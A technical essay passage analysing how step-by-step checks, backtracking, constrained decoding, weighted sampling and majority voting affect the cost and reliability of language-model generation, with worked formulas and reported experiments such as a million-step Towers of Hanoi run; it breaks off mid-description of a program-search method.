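Suppose the check keeps passing steps at the rate $a$ even after a mistake, as it might if it judges each line of a proof separately. A run of $n$ accepted steps then takes $n/a$ draws on average. All $n$ steps are good with probability $s^n$, so with an exact final check the searcher needs $1/s^n$ runs on average. The total cost is

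$$C = \frac{n}{a\,s^n}.$$

This has the same form as $n/p^n$, the expected number of steps drawn in whole-output sampling, with $s$ in place of $p$ and an extra factor of $1/a$ for the redraws. A leaky check makes each step more likely to be good, as a better generator would, but all the steps still have to be good in the same run.

The table shows how much work the search takes for 100 steps when one step in ten is good and the check never rejects a good step ($p = 0.1$, $\beta = 0$).

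| False acceptance rate ($\alpha$) | Accepted steps that are good ($s$) | Chance that a finished output is good | Average step draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 0.41 | about 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 1 in 5,500 | about 5 million |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 1 in $7.5 \times 10^{27}$ | about $4 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 1 (accepts everything) | 10% | 1 in $10^{100}$ | $10^{102}$ |

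With $\alpha = 0.01$, the check is right on 99.1% of draws, yet the search takes 5,000 times as long as it would with a perfect check. The search is still far shorter than sampling whole outputs, but it also grows exponentially with the number of steps. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the number of draws from about 5 million to about 56 billion.

A poor check can save much work and still leave success out of reach. The check modelled on the medical test, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, raises the share of good lines from one in ten to one in four. If its false rejections are transient, finding a valid twenty-line proof takes about $6 \times 10^{13}$ line draws. That is roughly 33 million times fewer than whole-output sampling takes, but far more than the 200 draws needed with a flawless check.

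These figures also hold only if the final check is exact. Without such a check, the searcher would accept the first finished output, which at $\alpha = 0.01$ is almost certainly bad.

### How strict the check has to be

For $\beta = 0$, the definition of $s$ gives

$$\frac{1}{s^n} = \left(1 + \frac{(1-p)\,\alpha}{p}\right)^n \le e^{\,n(1-p)\alpha/p}.$$

The exponent stays below 1, and the average number of runs below $e \approx 2.7$, as long as

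$$\alpha < \frac{p}{n(1-p)}.$$

For 100 steps with $p = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.001. It falls to about 0.0001 if the output grows to 1,000 steps, or if it stays at 100 steps but $p$ drops to 0.01. Longer outputs give the check more chances to let a mistake through, and when good steps are rarer, the generator produces more bad ones before each good one. A loose check is enough when the generator is reliable. At $p = 0.9$ and 100 steps, the limit is 0.09.

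The same rule is easier to interpret using odds. Before the check, the odds that a step is good are $p$ to $1-p$, and passing the check multiplies them by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$. For 100 steps with $p = 0.1$, the rule requires a multiplier of at least about 900, but a check that accepts every good step and one in a hundred bad steps has a multiplier of only 100.

The multiplier can also be high when the check rejects many good steps, as long as it accepts a much smaller share of bad steps than of good ones. For example, a check might reject nine good steps in ten but accept only one bad step in 10,000. If its false rejections are transient, the search takes about 24,000 draws, compared with 5 million for the check with $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. If the false rejections are persistent, the searcher may need a more lenient setting, but raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the average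 number of runs from 2.4 to about 5,500.

Showing that $\alpha$ is low enough takes a large test. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.001, a tester needs the check to reject about 3,000 bad steps without passing any. Those steps also have to resemble the generator's own mistakes. If one kind of mistake makes up 1% of the generator's bad steps and always passes, $\alpha$ is at least 0.01, and a test set without that kind of mistake would miss it.

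The threshold assumes that leaks occur throughout the output. A leak at a single hard step does much less harm. Consider again twenty steps, where one succeeds once in a million tries and the other nineteen succeed half the time. With $\alpha = 0.001$ at every step, the searcher needs about 1,020 runs, because nearly every step accepted at the hard position is bad. But the total number of draws rises only from 1,000,038 to about 1.06 million, because the searcher has to make about a million draws at the hard step in any case, and each new run adds only about 38 draws for the easy steps. The number of final checks rises much more, from one to about 1,020.

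### Finding a dead end before the output is finished

Many mistakes come to light before the end. A compiler may accept a misspelt name while a function is incomplete and report it once the function is finished. Suppose that every dead end becomes visible by the end of the block of $d$ steps in which it arises, and that the searcher then returns to the start of that block, the last point known to be sound. Each attempt at a block takes $d/a$ draws and succeeds with probability $s^d$. There are $n/d$ blocks, so the total cost is

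$$C_d = \frac{n}{d} \times \frac{d}{a\,s^d} = \frac{n}{a\,s^d}.$$

The exponent is now the delay $d$ instead of the full length $n$. With 100 steps, $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, the average numbers of draws are:

| Delay in steps ($d$) | Draws at $\alpha = 0.01$ | Draws at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | about 2,200 | about 320,000 |
| 25 | about 7,900 | about 4.9 billion |
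| 100 | about 5 million | about $4 \times 10^{30}$ |

The highest tolerable $\alpha$ changes in the same way, from $p/(n(1-p))$ to $p/(d(1-p))$. With a delay of ten steps, a check with $\alpha = 0.01$ is strict enough for an output of any length.

If the later evidence also identifies the bad step, the searcher can keep everything before it. For each good step, the check accepts $(1-s)/s$ bad ones on average, and each of these wastes at most $d$ accepted steps. The cost is then at most

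$$\frac{n}{a}\left(1 + d\,\frac{1-s}{s}\right),$$

which grows only linearly with the delay. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it is about 1,700 draws for $d = 10$, and about 9,200 even if every mistake stays hidden until the hundredth step.

In some problems, checking each step doesn't reveal dead ends early. In the knapsack example with five weights, a searcher who checks only the running total discovers a dead end at the last item, so the delay equals the length of the output and the search still takes exponential time.

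A long run of rejections can also be a sign that an earlier step was a mistake. The formulas so far assume that steps pass as often after a mistake as before it. Suppose instead that every step after a mistake is bad and passes only at the rate $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, each further step takes 100 draws instead of about nine, and a searcher who keeps going regardless needs nearly 50 million draws in total instead of 5 million. But forty rejections in a row happen about 1% of the time at a live prefix and 67% of the time at a dead one, so it makes sense to go back after a long run of rejections.

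A late check helps only a procedure that can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example where each new prefix's score equals the true value of the prefix one step earlier. All candidates for the next step then get the same score, so a procedure that only moves forward chooses among them as if it had no score. A procedure that can erase steps can still use the score to judge the previous step and decide whether to erase it.

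### Erasing a fixed number of tokens

In practice, the searcher often doesn't know how far back the mistake lies. Botta and colleagues handle this by erasing a fixed number of tokens whenever the step check fails. The user sets this number, called the stride $B$, and a quota $Q$ for how many times the algorithm may backtrack. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a token from the generator and add it to the prefix.
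2. If the quota is not used up, run the step check. If the prefix passes, go back to 1.
3. If it fails, erase the last $B$ tokens, including the new one, and reduce the quota by one.
4. Fill the $B$ empty positions with the generator's most probable token each time, without checking them. Then go back to 1.
5. Stop when the generator produces its end marker or the output reaches the maximum length.

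The quota keeps the algorithm from getting stuck. With $B = Q = 4$, an output of 100 tokens takes at most 116 calls to the generator. But once the quota is used up, the algorithm keeps every further token without checking it, so it may return an output that the check would reject.

Ordinary stepwise sampling erases only the rejected token, which doesn't help if an earlier token caused the trouble. Erasing several tokens gives the generator a chance to choose differently, and in tests on strings of brackets, erasing more tokens at a time repaired more mistakes. Botta and colleagues found that the generator makes mistakes after unusual prefixes, so they refill the gap with the most probable tokens, which lead back to more familiar prefixes.

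The stride corresponds to the delay $d$. If it is shorter than the delay, the mistake may remain in the prefix, and if it is longer, the algorithm erases good tokens. Refilling also limits what repeated backtracking can do. Suppose that the next token after a refill is rejected too. The algorithm erases that token and all but the first of the tokens it just filled in. The most probable continuation hasn't changed, so the algorithm writes the same tokens again and adds only one new token, in place of the rejected one. Any mistake in the repeated tokens or further back therefore remains. Rohatgi and colleagues instead make backtracking random, with probabilities that depend on the scores.

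### When every token is legal

Grammar-constrained generation is a widely used step check, and passing it is necessary for success but often far from sufficient. A grammar is a set of formal rules that defines which strings are valid, for example as JSON or database queries. At each step, a program finds which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed ones. This has the same effect on the output as redrawing illegal tokens until a legal one appears.

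Whether such a check is near-sufficient depends on the property the user wants. If the user wants only a valid string, an exact grammar check has $\alpha = \beta = 0$. If the user wants a query that answers a particular question, the check may still have $\beta = 0$, but $\alpha$ can be high because most legal queries answer other questions. The check removes only syntax errors, so the generator must still find the right query among the legal ones.

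Even when the only goal is valid output, a token that passes the check may leave the generator with little chance of finishing. In JSON, for example, a model can keep adding permitted whitespace and never complete the output. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, such repetition is more common with smaller models, and penalising recently repeated tokens doesn't remove its cause.

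The rules can also force a model to write text that it would otherwise hardly ever write. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that would naturally reply "The answer is 14." but has to begin with the opening brace of a JSON object. The brace and several of the tokens after it may each have a tiny probability. In a small worked example, the combined probability of the legal tokens never exceeded 0.53 and was close to zero near the start. According to the paper, decoding can then drift towards prefixes that are easy to continue legally instead of towards correct solutions.

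Rohatgi and colleagues tested a milder restriction by having a small model write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". Blocking the letter enforces the rule but can leave the model with an awkward beginning. Their method, which backtracks at random, produced more coherent sentences than blocking alone across a broad range of settings, as judged by another language model.

### Two problems and one sampler

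In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues identify two problems with allowing only legal tokens. First, a language model may have more than 100,000 tokens to choose from, and testing them all at every step can be very slow. Software can do much of this work in advance for common types of grammar, but not for constraints that are arbitrary programs. Second, even when every token is legal, good continuations of the resulting prefix can be rare or absent.

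Their example of the second problem is a sentence in which no word may have more than five letters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has followed the rule so far, but it now has to end the word there, although "mortg" isn't a word. The model went wrong when it started writing "mortgage", several letters before the check could detect a violation.

Checking each step can lengthen a search even when the check correctly identifies which prefixes can lead to a valid output. Suppose a generator writes two letters, and only "aa" and "ba" are valid. The first letter is "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1. The second is "a" with probability 0.01 after "a" and 0.99 after "b". Both first letters can lead to a valid output, so the check accepts either one. Nine times in ten, the search keeps "a" and then needs 100 draws on average to produce the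 second "a". Averaged over both first letters, stepwise sampling takes about 91 letter draws, nearly five times as many as whole-output sampling, which takes fewer than 19.

The quantity that reveals the trouble is the total probability of the legal next tokens, which Lipkin and colleagues call $Z$. It is the acceptance rate at the current prefix. It is 0.01 after "a" and 0.99 after "b", and it is very low after "mortg". Adding up the probabilities of all legal tokens gives $Z$ exactly, but that requires the slow test of the whole vocabulary. The new sampler estimates it from a few tests:

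1. Draw a token from the model and test it. If it is illegal, remove it from the list so that it can't come up again, and repeat until a token passes. Keep this token.
2. Without restoring the illegal tokens, continue in the same way until another draw passes, which may produce the same token.
3. Let $\psi_0$ be the total probability of the tokens rejected in the first round, and $n$ the number rejected in both rounds. Estimate $Z$ as $(1-\psi_0)/(n+1)$.

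The second round's only purpose is to improve the estimate. The estimate is right on average. For example, suppose one legal token has probability 0.1 and one illegal token has probability 0.9. The estimate then equals 1 with probability 0.01, 0.5 with probability 0.09 and 0.05 with probability 0.9, so its average is $0.01 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.1$, the legal token's probability.

Removing rejected tokens saves many tests when a few illegal tokens are very probable. Suppose the legal tokens have a total probability of 0.1, one illegal token has probability 0.8, and a thousand other illegal tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. Finding a legal token then takes about 2.9 tests on average, compared with ten if rejected tokens could be drawn again. The second round raises the total to about five. In an experiment on matching text patterns, the sampler typically tested two or three tokens per step.

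To address the second problem, the method combines this sampler with sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several outputs side by side. The outputs start with equal weights, and after every token the program multiplies each output's weight by the estimate of $Z$. When the weights become very unequal, the program draws a new set of outputs from the current one in proportion to weight. Low-weight outputs tend to disappear, and copies of high-weight ones replace them, much as splitting copies the particles that get deeper into a shield. The searcher doesn't need to know how far back a mistake occurred, because another output may have avoided it.

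The weights also correct the proportions of the finished outputs, because the distortion from stepwise sampling depends on the same products of acceptance rates. *AdapTrack* (2025) also derives this. In the two-letter example, stepwise sampling produces "aa" with probability 0.9 and "ba" with probability 0.1, and their weights are 0.01 and 0.99. Multiplying probability by weight gives 0.009 for "aa" and 0.099 for "ba", so "aa" gets one-twelfth of the total, which is its correct proportion.

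With only a few outputs, however, the correction is incomplete. If five outputs run side by side, all five begin with "a" 59% of the time, and no weighting can then produce "ba". Even exact weights only reduce how often the procedure returns "aa" from 90% to about 60%, while the correct rate is 8%.

### What the correction gains

Lipkin and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks, using 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely a compound resembles a drug for the molecule task, and the share of correct outputs for the others. The whole-output method generated ten outputs and discarded the invalid ones, while the weighted method generated five in parallel.

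| Task | No check | Legal tokens only | Whole-output check | Legal tokens with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| JSON documents | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Stating a goal formally | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Designing molecules | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Matching text patterns | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The sampler largely solves the speed problem. On text patterns, the only task where testing the whole vocabulary was practical, doing so took 6.9 seconds per output. The sampler, which draws tokens and removes the illegal ones, took 0.13 seconds, about a fiftieth of the time, with no loss of accuracy.

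The weights help most where the step check lets dead ends through. For molecules and text patterns, the check accepts a prefix only if a valid ending exists, and the weights don't improve the scores. For the task of stating goals, the check is looser, and the weights raise the score from 0.18 to 0.53. But that check had the unusual advantage of access to a correct plan. It simulated the plan and compared the result with the goal written so far, so a searcher without such a plan couldn't run it.

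Checking only finished outputs does much worse on text patterns than allowing only legal tokens, even with ten outputs to choose from. Lipkin and colleagues also tried a method that draws each token freely and drops an output as soon as its prefix fails the check. On the two tasks with exact checks, their own sampler did better with one output than this method with tens of outputs. Both methods detect an illegal token immediately, but their sampler redraws only that token and keeps the rest of the prefix.

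Developing five weighted outputs took between about 2.6 and 5 times as long as producing one output from legal tokens. On database queries, this raised accuracy only from 0.57 to 0.61, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The check there tests syntax, while the score depends on whether the query returns the right data. A query can therefore be legal at every token and easy for the model to finish, but still return the wrong data.

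The method can work with a check that accepts some prefixes that can no longer succeed, because the weights and the final check can remove them later. However, Lipkin and colleagues do not allow the check to reject any prefix that could still succeed.

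## Can repetition repair an unreliable step check?

If an output has 100 steps and one newly generated step in ten is good, the search needs a check that accepts only about one bad step in a thousand. A check that accepts one in ten is much too loose. But if its mistakes are random from run to run, the searcher can run it several times on the same step and follow the majority.

### When every run errs independently

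Suppose a check gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, for good and bad steps alike, and each run errs independently of the others. The majority of three runs is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has probability $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$. With five runs the probability is 0.0086, and with nine it is 0.0009. In general, if a single run is wrong with probability $e < 1/2$, the majority of $r$ runs is wrong with probability at most

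$$\left(2\sqrt{e(1-e)}\right)^r,$$

which is $0.6^r$ in this example.

Each further run therefore cuts the error by a constant factor, while the highest tolerable $\alpha$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. So the number of runs has to grow only as the logarithm of $n$. For $p = 0.1$ and a check that errs one time in ten:

| Steps ($n$) | Highest tolerable $\alpha$ | Runs needed per step check |
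|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0011 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.00011 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000011 | 27 |

The searcher draws about $n/p$ steps and runs the check $r$ times on each, so the total work grows as $n \log n$. For a million steps, the searcher runs this check about 270 million times, compared with 10 million times for a flawless check.

The logarithm is sometimes unavoidable. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks in which nothing after a wrong step reveals the mistake. It proves that a searcher that can only sample each step repeatedly needs on the order of $n \log n$ model calls for these tasks, and that a perfect check of each step reduces this to order $n$.

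Redrawing steps can't replace rerunning the check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that more redraws make it more likely that some step passes, but don't make the passing steps more reliable. If no later step can repair a mistake, an output of $n$ steps is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ only if the share of bad steps among the accepted ones is at most $1-(1-\delta)^{1/n}$, or roughly $\delta/n$. For 100 steps and a 5% chance that the output is wrong, the limit is about one bad step in every 2,000 accepted.

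A searcher could also require every run to accept the step. This takes fewer runs than a majority vote to stop bad steps, but it rejects more good ones. Suppose a check accepts one bad step in ten and rejects four good steps in ten ($\beta = 0.4$). For a million steps, nine unanimous runs are strict enough, but a good step passes all nine only 1% of the time. A majority of 27 runs is also strict enough, and a good step passes 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the errors, the total work grows as $n \log n$ with majorities but can grow as a higher power of $n$ with unanimity. The difference matters little when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, eight unanimous runs are enough for a million steps, and a good step still passes 43% of the time.

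John von Neumann used the same principle to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts, placing majority elements after every level. According to *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026), such a circuit needs redundancy that grows as the logarithm of its size, and works only if the parts fail rarely enough. The paper also reports that repetition doesn't raise the tolerance to systematic errors in its own version of the scheme.

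### Agreement in place of a check

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used repetition to get a language model through more than a million steps without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, requests each step from the model several times and accepts an answer once enough replies agree on it. It has no separate step check.

The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

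For each move, MAKER collects replies until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. To see how reliable this is, suppose that each reply is right with probability $p$, and that all the wrong replies agree with one another. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap its right and wrong votes. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Because the original has exactly $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, the swapped sequence is less probable by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$. Every losing sequence is the swapped version of a winning one, so the same factor gives the odds of a wrong decision to a right one:

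$$\Pr(\text{right decision}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

This is the classical gambler's ruin formula for the chance that a gambler who wins each bet with probability $p$ gets $k$ bets ahead before falling $k$ behind.

All $n$ steps come out right with this probability raised to the power $n$. For that to be at least a target $R$, the lead has to be

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(R^{-1/n} - 1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil,$$

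where the brackets mean rounding up. For $p = 0.99$, a million steps and $R = 0.9$, the fraction is about 3.5, so $k = 4$. A lead of three votes would finish without a mistake only 36% of the time, while a lead of four does so 99% of the time. Since $k$ grows as the logarithm of $n$, making the task 99 times longer raises the required lead by only one vote.

Getting $k$ votes ahead takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average. In this example that is 4.1 votes per step, or 4.1 million model calls for a million steps. Without voting, the chance of getting every step right would be about $10^{-4365}$.

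The voting works well only on small units. If each reply contains $m$ steps, two replies agree only when all $m$ match, and a reply is entirely right with probability $p^m$. Meyerson and colleagues find that the total cost then grows as

$$p^{-m}\, n \ln n.$$

The same penalty factor, $p^{-m}$, applies to an exact check that runs only once every $m$ steps. In the example, 100 steps per reply would raise the total from 4.1 million step draws to 8.3 million, and 1,000 steps per reply would raise it to about 47 billion.

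### The 20-disk experiment

Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a sample of moves, then used their formulas to estimate what each model would cost to run on the full puzzle. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with $k = 3$. Each request contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next request.

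MAKER discarded any reply that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens and requested another. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The first three votes decided most steps. After that, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts for independent errors. A simpler rule, accepting the first answer to reach three votes, would also have produced a perfect solution.

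Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In sample replies, the model sometimes read the bottom disk of a peg as the top one and then made an illegal move. In two of the wrong replies, it chose the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so the replies counted as votes for different answers. This split made it easier for the right answer to win than if both votes had gone to the same wrong answer.

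### Why this is not a search for something rare

The experiment shows that voting can make a model carry out known instructions reliably over a very long task. Meyerson and colleagues call this ability execution and distinguish it from insight, the ability to find a plan. They supplied the strategy in every request and divided the task into steps in advance. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test language models on long tasks.

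If the model makes each move only once, with one error in a thousand, the probability of a flawless solution is about $10^{-456}$. But at nearly every step, the right move was by far the most common answer. Even at move 10,241 it was ahead, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more replies after the vote. Voting picks the most common answer, so it can't find a good step that the generator seldom produces. Suppose one in ten proposed lines of a proof is good, always the same line, and one particular bad line comes up twice as often. If voting stops when one line leads by three votes, the good line wins only 11% of the time. With a required lead of ten votes, it wins 0.1% of the time. A repeated step check can do better, because it only has to judge each step correctly more often than not, however rare the good steps are.

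Voting can fail even when most replies are right, because correct replies may not match. *DIANOIA* (2026) describes this problem for code. If six different correct programs each come up 10% of the time and one wrong program comes up 20% of the time, the wrong one gets the most votes. *DIANOIA* also says that majority voting amplifies errors when the model is right less than half the time. That is true if the wrong replies agree, but a right answer that comes up 30% of the time still gets the most votes if the wrong ones are scattered.

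In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model break the multiplication of two five- or six-digit numbers into steps itself, and vote on the breakdown as well as on the answers. As they raised the number of votes, the system eventually solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This removes the need to supply the steps, at least for arithmetic, but the voting still depends on the model suggesting good breakdowns often.

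### Steps where the wrong answer is the favourite

The formulas also assume that no step is much harder than the rest. Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. But the true rate of double errors could still be as high as three in 10,000, or about 300 moves in the full puzzle. In the full run, they found many more moves where the first two votes were both wrong than the one or two expected from independent errors, at least before they discarded the suspicious replies.

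If the wrong answer is the most probable one at even a single step, more votes make the right answer less likely to win there. With $p = 0.45$ at that step, the right answer wins 35% of the time at $k = 3$ and 12% at $k = 10$. Restarting the whole task doesn't help much either, because the new attempt has to get through the same step.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of $N$ coloured pieces must swap places along a row. They gave the models the optimal strategy and required a lead of three votes, but didn't discard suspicious replies. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with $N = 11$, but only 16% of the time with $N = 12$. The number of moves rises only from 143 to 168, so length can't explain the drop. Most moves were almost always right, but a few went wrong more than half the time, usually because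 the model left out a piece when copying a long run of identical ones.

In Towers of Hanoi, the same model's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that failures in a version of the puzzle are consistent with a build-up of small random errors, which repetition removes. MAKER's success therefore depended partly on the choice of puzzle.

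Pushkin and Abbé get past many of the hard steps by changing the model's input. When several replies disagree about a move, their method has the model write out eight moves at a time, from the current position and from the one before, and counts votes for the disputed move across these longer replies. GPT-5.2 got one hard move right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. For o4-mini, the method raised the success rate at $N = 12$ from 16% to 56%, using about 4.4 times as many tokens. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so a vote among different models might avoid some of them.

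### The limit set by shared errors

The same problem puts a ceiling on what a repeated step check can do. Suppose that a share $\alpha_0$ of bad steps fools every run of the check. Repetition reduces the other false acceptances towards zero, but $\alpha$ never falls below $\alpha_0$. Setting $\alpha_0$ equal to the highest tolerable rate, $p/(n(1-p))$, gives the length at which repetition stops being enough:

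$$n^* = \frac{p}{\alpha_0\,(1-p)}.$$

Up to this length, a searcher with an exact final check needs fewer than three complete attempts on average. Beyond it, the number of attempts grows exponentially again, multiplying by roughly 2.7 with every further $n^*$ steps.

| Shared errors ($\alpha_0$) | $n^*$ at $p = 0.1$ | $n^*$ at $p = 0.9$ | $n^*$ at $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 900 | 9,900 |
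| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 9,000 | 99,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 90,000 | 990,000 |

The check in the first example, which errs one time in ten, needed nine runs for an output of 100 steps. If its errors are independent, the searcher then makes about two complete attempts. But if 1% of bad steps pass every run, the searcher makes about 11,000 complete attempts with nine runs, and about 5,500 even with unlimited runs.

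With majority voting, a bad step that passes 60% of the time will almost always win a large vote, so it does nearly the same damage as one that passes every run. The relevant $\alpha_0$ is therefore the share of bad steps that the check accepts more than half the time.

In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the software company Lyzr try to reduce shared errors by having different models vote on each step. They report an error correlation of 0.42 between replies from one model, 0.18 after they made its sampling more random, and 0.08 between models from different families. (A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide.) They claim that up to 13 votes from models that are each wrong 5% of the time reduce the error rate to 3.4 in a million.

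Their own theory doesn't support that figure. For voters with error rate $e$ and correlation $\rho$, they bound the error of the vote by

$$(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\, e,$$

where $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error of the vote if the voters are independent. At $\rho = 0.08$ and $e = 0.05$, the second term alone is 4,000 in a million. The paper says that its target can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 with 11 voters, but this comes from a mistake in the algebra. Solving the inequality correctly for 13 voters gives about 0.00005, and 11 voters miss the target even if they are independent.

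### How often language-model judges err together

Other measurements also show substantial correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models that judged which of two replies was better, and calculates that the ten provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ for $N$ judges with average correlation $\rho$, never exceeds $1/\rho$, so at this correlation even an unlimited number of judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, which suggests that rerunning a single judge would help even less.

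Larger panels have the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 models with human labels on three sets of language-understanding questions. On the hardest set, the average judge agreed with the human label 66.0% of the time, and the majority vote agreed 68.6% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the majority vote would have agreed more than 95% of the time. All 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 questions in the three sets. If errors were independent, the expected counts would be far below one. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or mislabeled, so the counts don't give a clean estimate of $\alpha_0$.

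Using a different type of judge, or a stronger one, doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for grading and found that the two made correlated errors. Switching to each company's more capable models did not remove the correlation.

The most harmful errors in a step check are those it shares with the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A check that uses a model closely related to the generator may therefore have a low $\alpha$ on bad steps in general but a much higher one on the bad steps this generator produces.

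These studies mostly concern finished answers, so they don't show how large $\alpha_0$ is for any particular step check. A tester can estimate it by collecting bad steps from the generator, running the check on each many times, and counting those that pass more than half the runs. A single run per step can't distinguish a check that errs at random on every bad step from one that always errs on the same few.

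## What tests with language models have found

A step check can't save more draws than the generator wastes without it. Every search has to draw at least the $n$ steps of the output it returns, and whole-output sampling draws $n/P$ steps on average. So no search that draws its output from the generator can beat whole-output sampling by more than a factor of

$$\frac{n/P}{n} = \frac{1}{P}.$$

If a language model already succeeds half the time, even a flawless step check can at most halve the number of draws needed on average. Researchers have mostly tested step checks on tasks that their models solve fairly often, so these tests could hardly have shown an exponential saving. The results are more useful for learning which errors real checks make and how much those errors hurt performance.

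### Brackets and test cases

Botta and colleagues tested their backtracking algorithm on strings of 32 round and square brackets, which have to close in the right order. They trained a small language model from scratch on strings with mostly round brackets, then gave it 10,000 unfinished strings with mostly square ones, each missing one to seven symbols. The step check was a single layer of weights that took the model's internal state as input. After training on 792 labelled strings, it classified 93% of new ones correctly.

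The model made about 462 mistakes without the check and 200 with up to four backtracks of four symbols each. When the model left out its least probable symbols, a common setting, checking and backtracking reduced the number from 240 to 179. The outputs stayed about as varied as before.

The model completed more than 95% of these strings correctly without any check, so $1/P$ is at most about 1.05. On prefixes that ended just before one of the model's mistakes, it succeeded only 33% of the time, and four backtracks of six symbols each raised this to 92%. Sampling whole outputs could probably have done about as well. If every such prefix has the same 33% chance of success, at least one of six fresh completions will be correct 91% of the time, and a simple program can pick it out. Six completions take at most 42 symbols, while four backtracks redraw up to 24.

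Much of the gain also came from refilling each gap with the model's most probable symbols. When the researchers removed this rule, the number of mistakes rose from 179 to 246, slightly more than with no check. The backtrack quota mattered too, since the algorithm had already used it up in all 225 remaining mistakes they examined.

The CodeLlama experiment asked a 7-billion-parameter model for 800 test cases, eight per prompt. A lenient threshold worked best. The experiment also compared backtracking with a single unchecked pass and with a blockwise method, which draws several candidates for each line and keeps the one that a learned check scores highest.

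| Method | Correct and distinct | Calls to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Single unchecked pass | 66.0% | 38,231 |
| Backtracking with the learned check | 71.4% | 39,443 |
| Best of two candidates per line | 68.4% | 39,364 |
| Best of four candidates per line | 62.3% | 65,496 |
| Best of eight candidates per line | 55.9% | 122,933 |

Backtracking gained 5.4 percentage points over the unchecked pass, but the standard error of the unchecked result was 4.2 points, so chance could explain the difference. The evidence is stronger when the model sampled more randomly. In that setting, backtracking raised the share from 26.9% to 44.0% with 14% more calls.

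Two control runs show that the learned check's errors mattered little. A check that gave random scores reached 66.3%, about the same as no check, and an exact check written by hand reached 71.9%, about the same as the learned one. Botta and colleagues suspect that the generator limited the results.

This test would not reveal an exponential saving even with a much weaker generator. It scores each test case separately, so one wrong test case doesn't lower the score for the other seven, and the total doesn't depend on a long product of probabilities. The comparison also omits whole-output rejection sampling, which would have run the finished test cases and discarded the wrong ones.

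### Programs that come with proofs

An earlier experiment, from 2024, used harder tasks and a check with a stronger guarantee. In *VerMCTS*, Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues gave a 34-billion-parameter code model 15 problems in Dafny and Coq, two languages in which software can verify a program together with a proof about it. One problem is to write a function that removes additions of zero from arithmetic expressions and prove that this never changes their value.

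The method builds a tree of partial programs:

1. Choose a partial program from the tree, favouring those that have led to good results or have had few tries.
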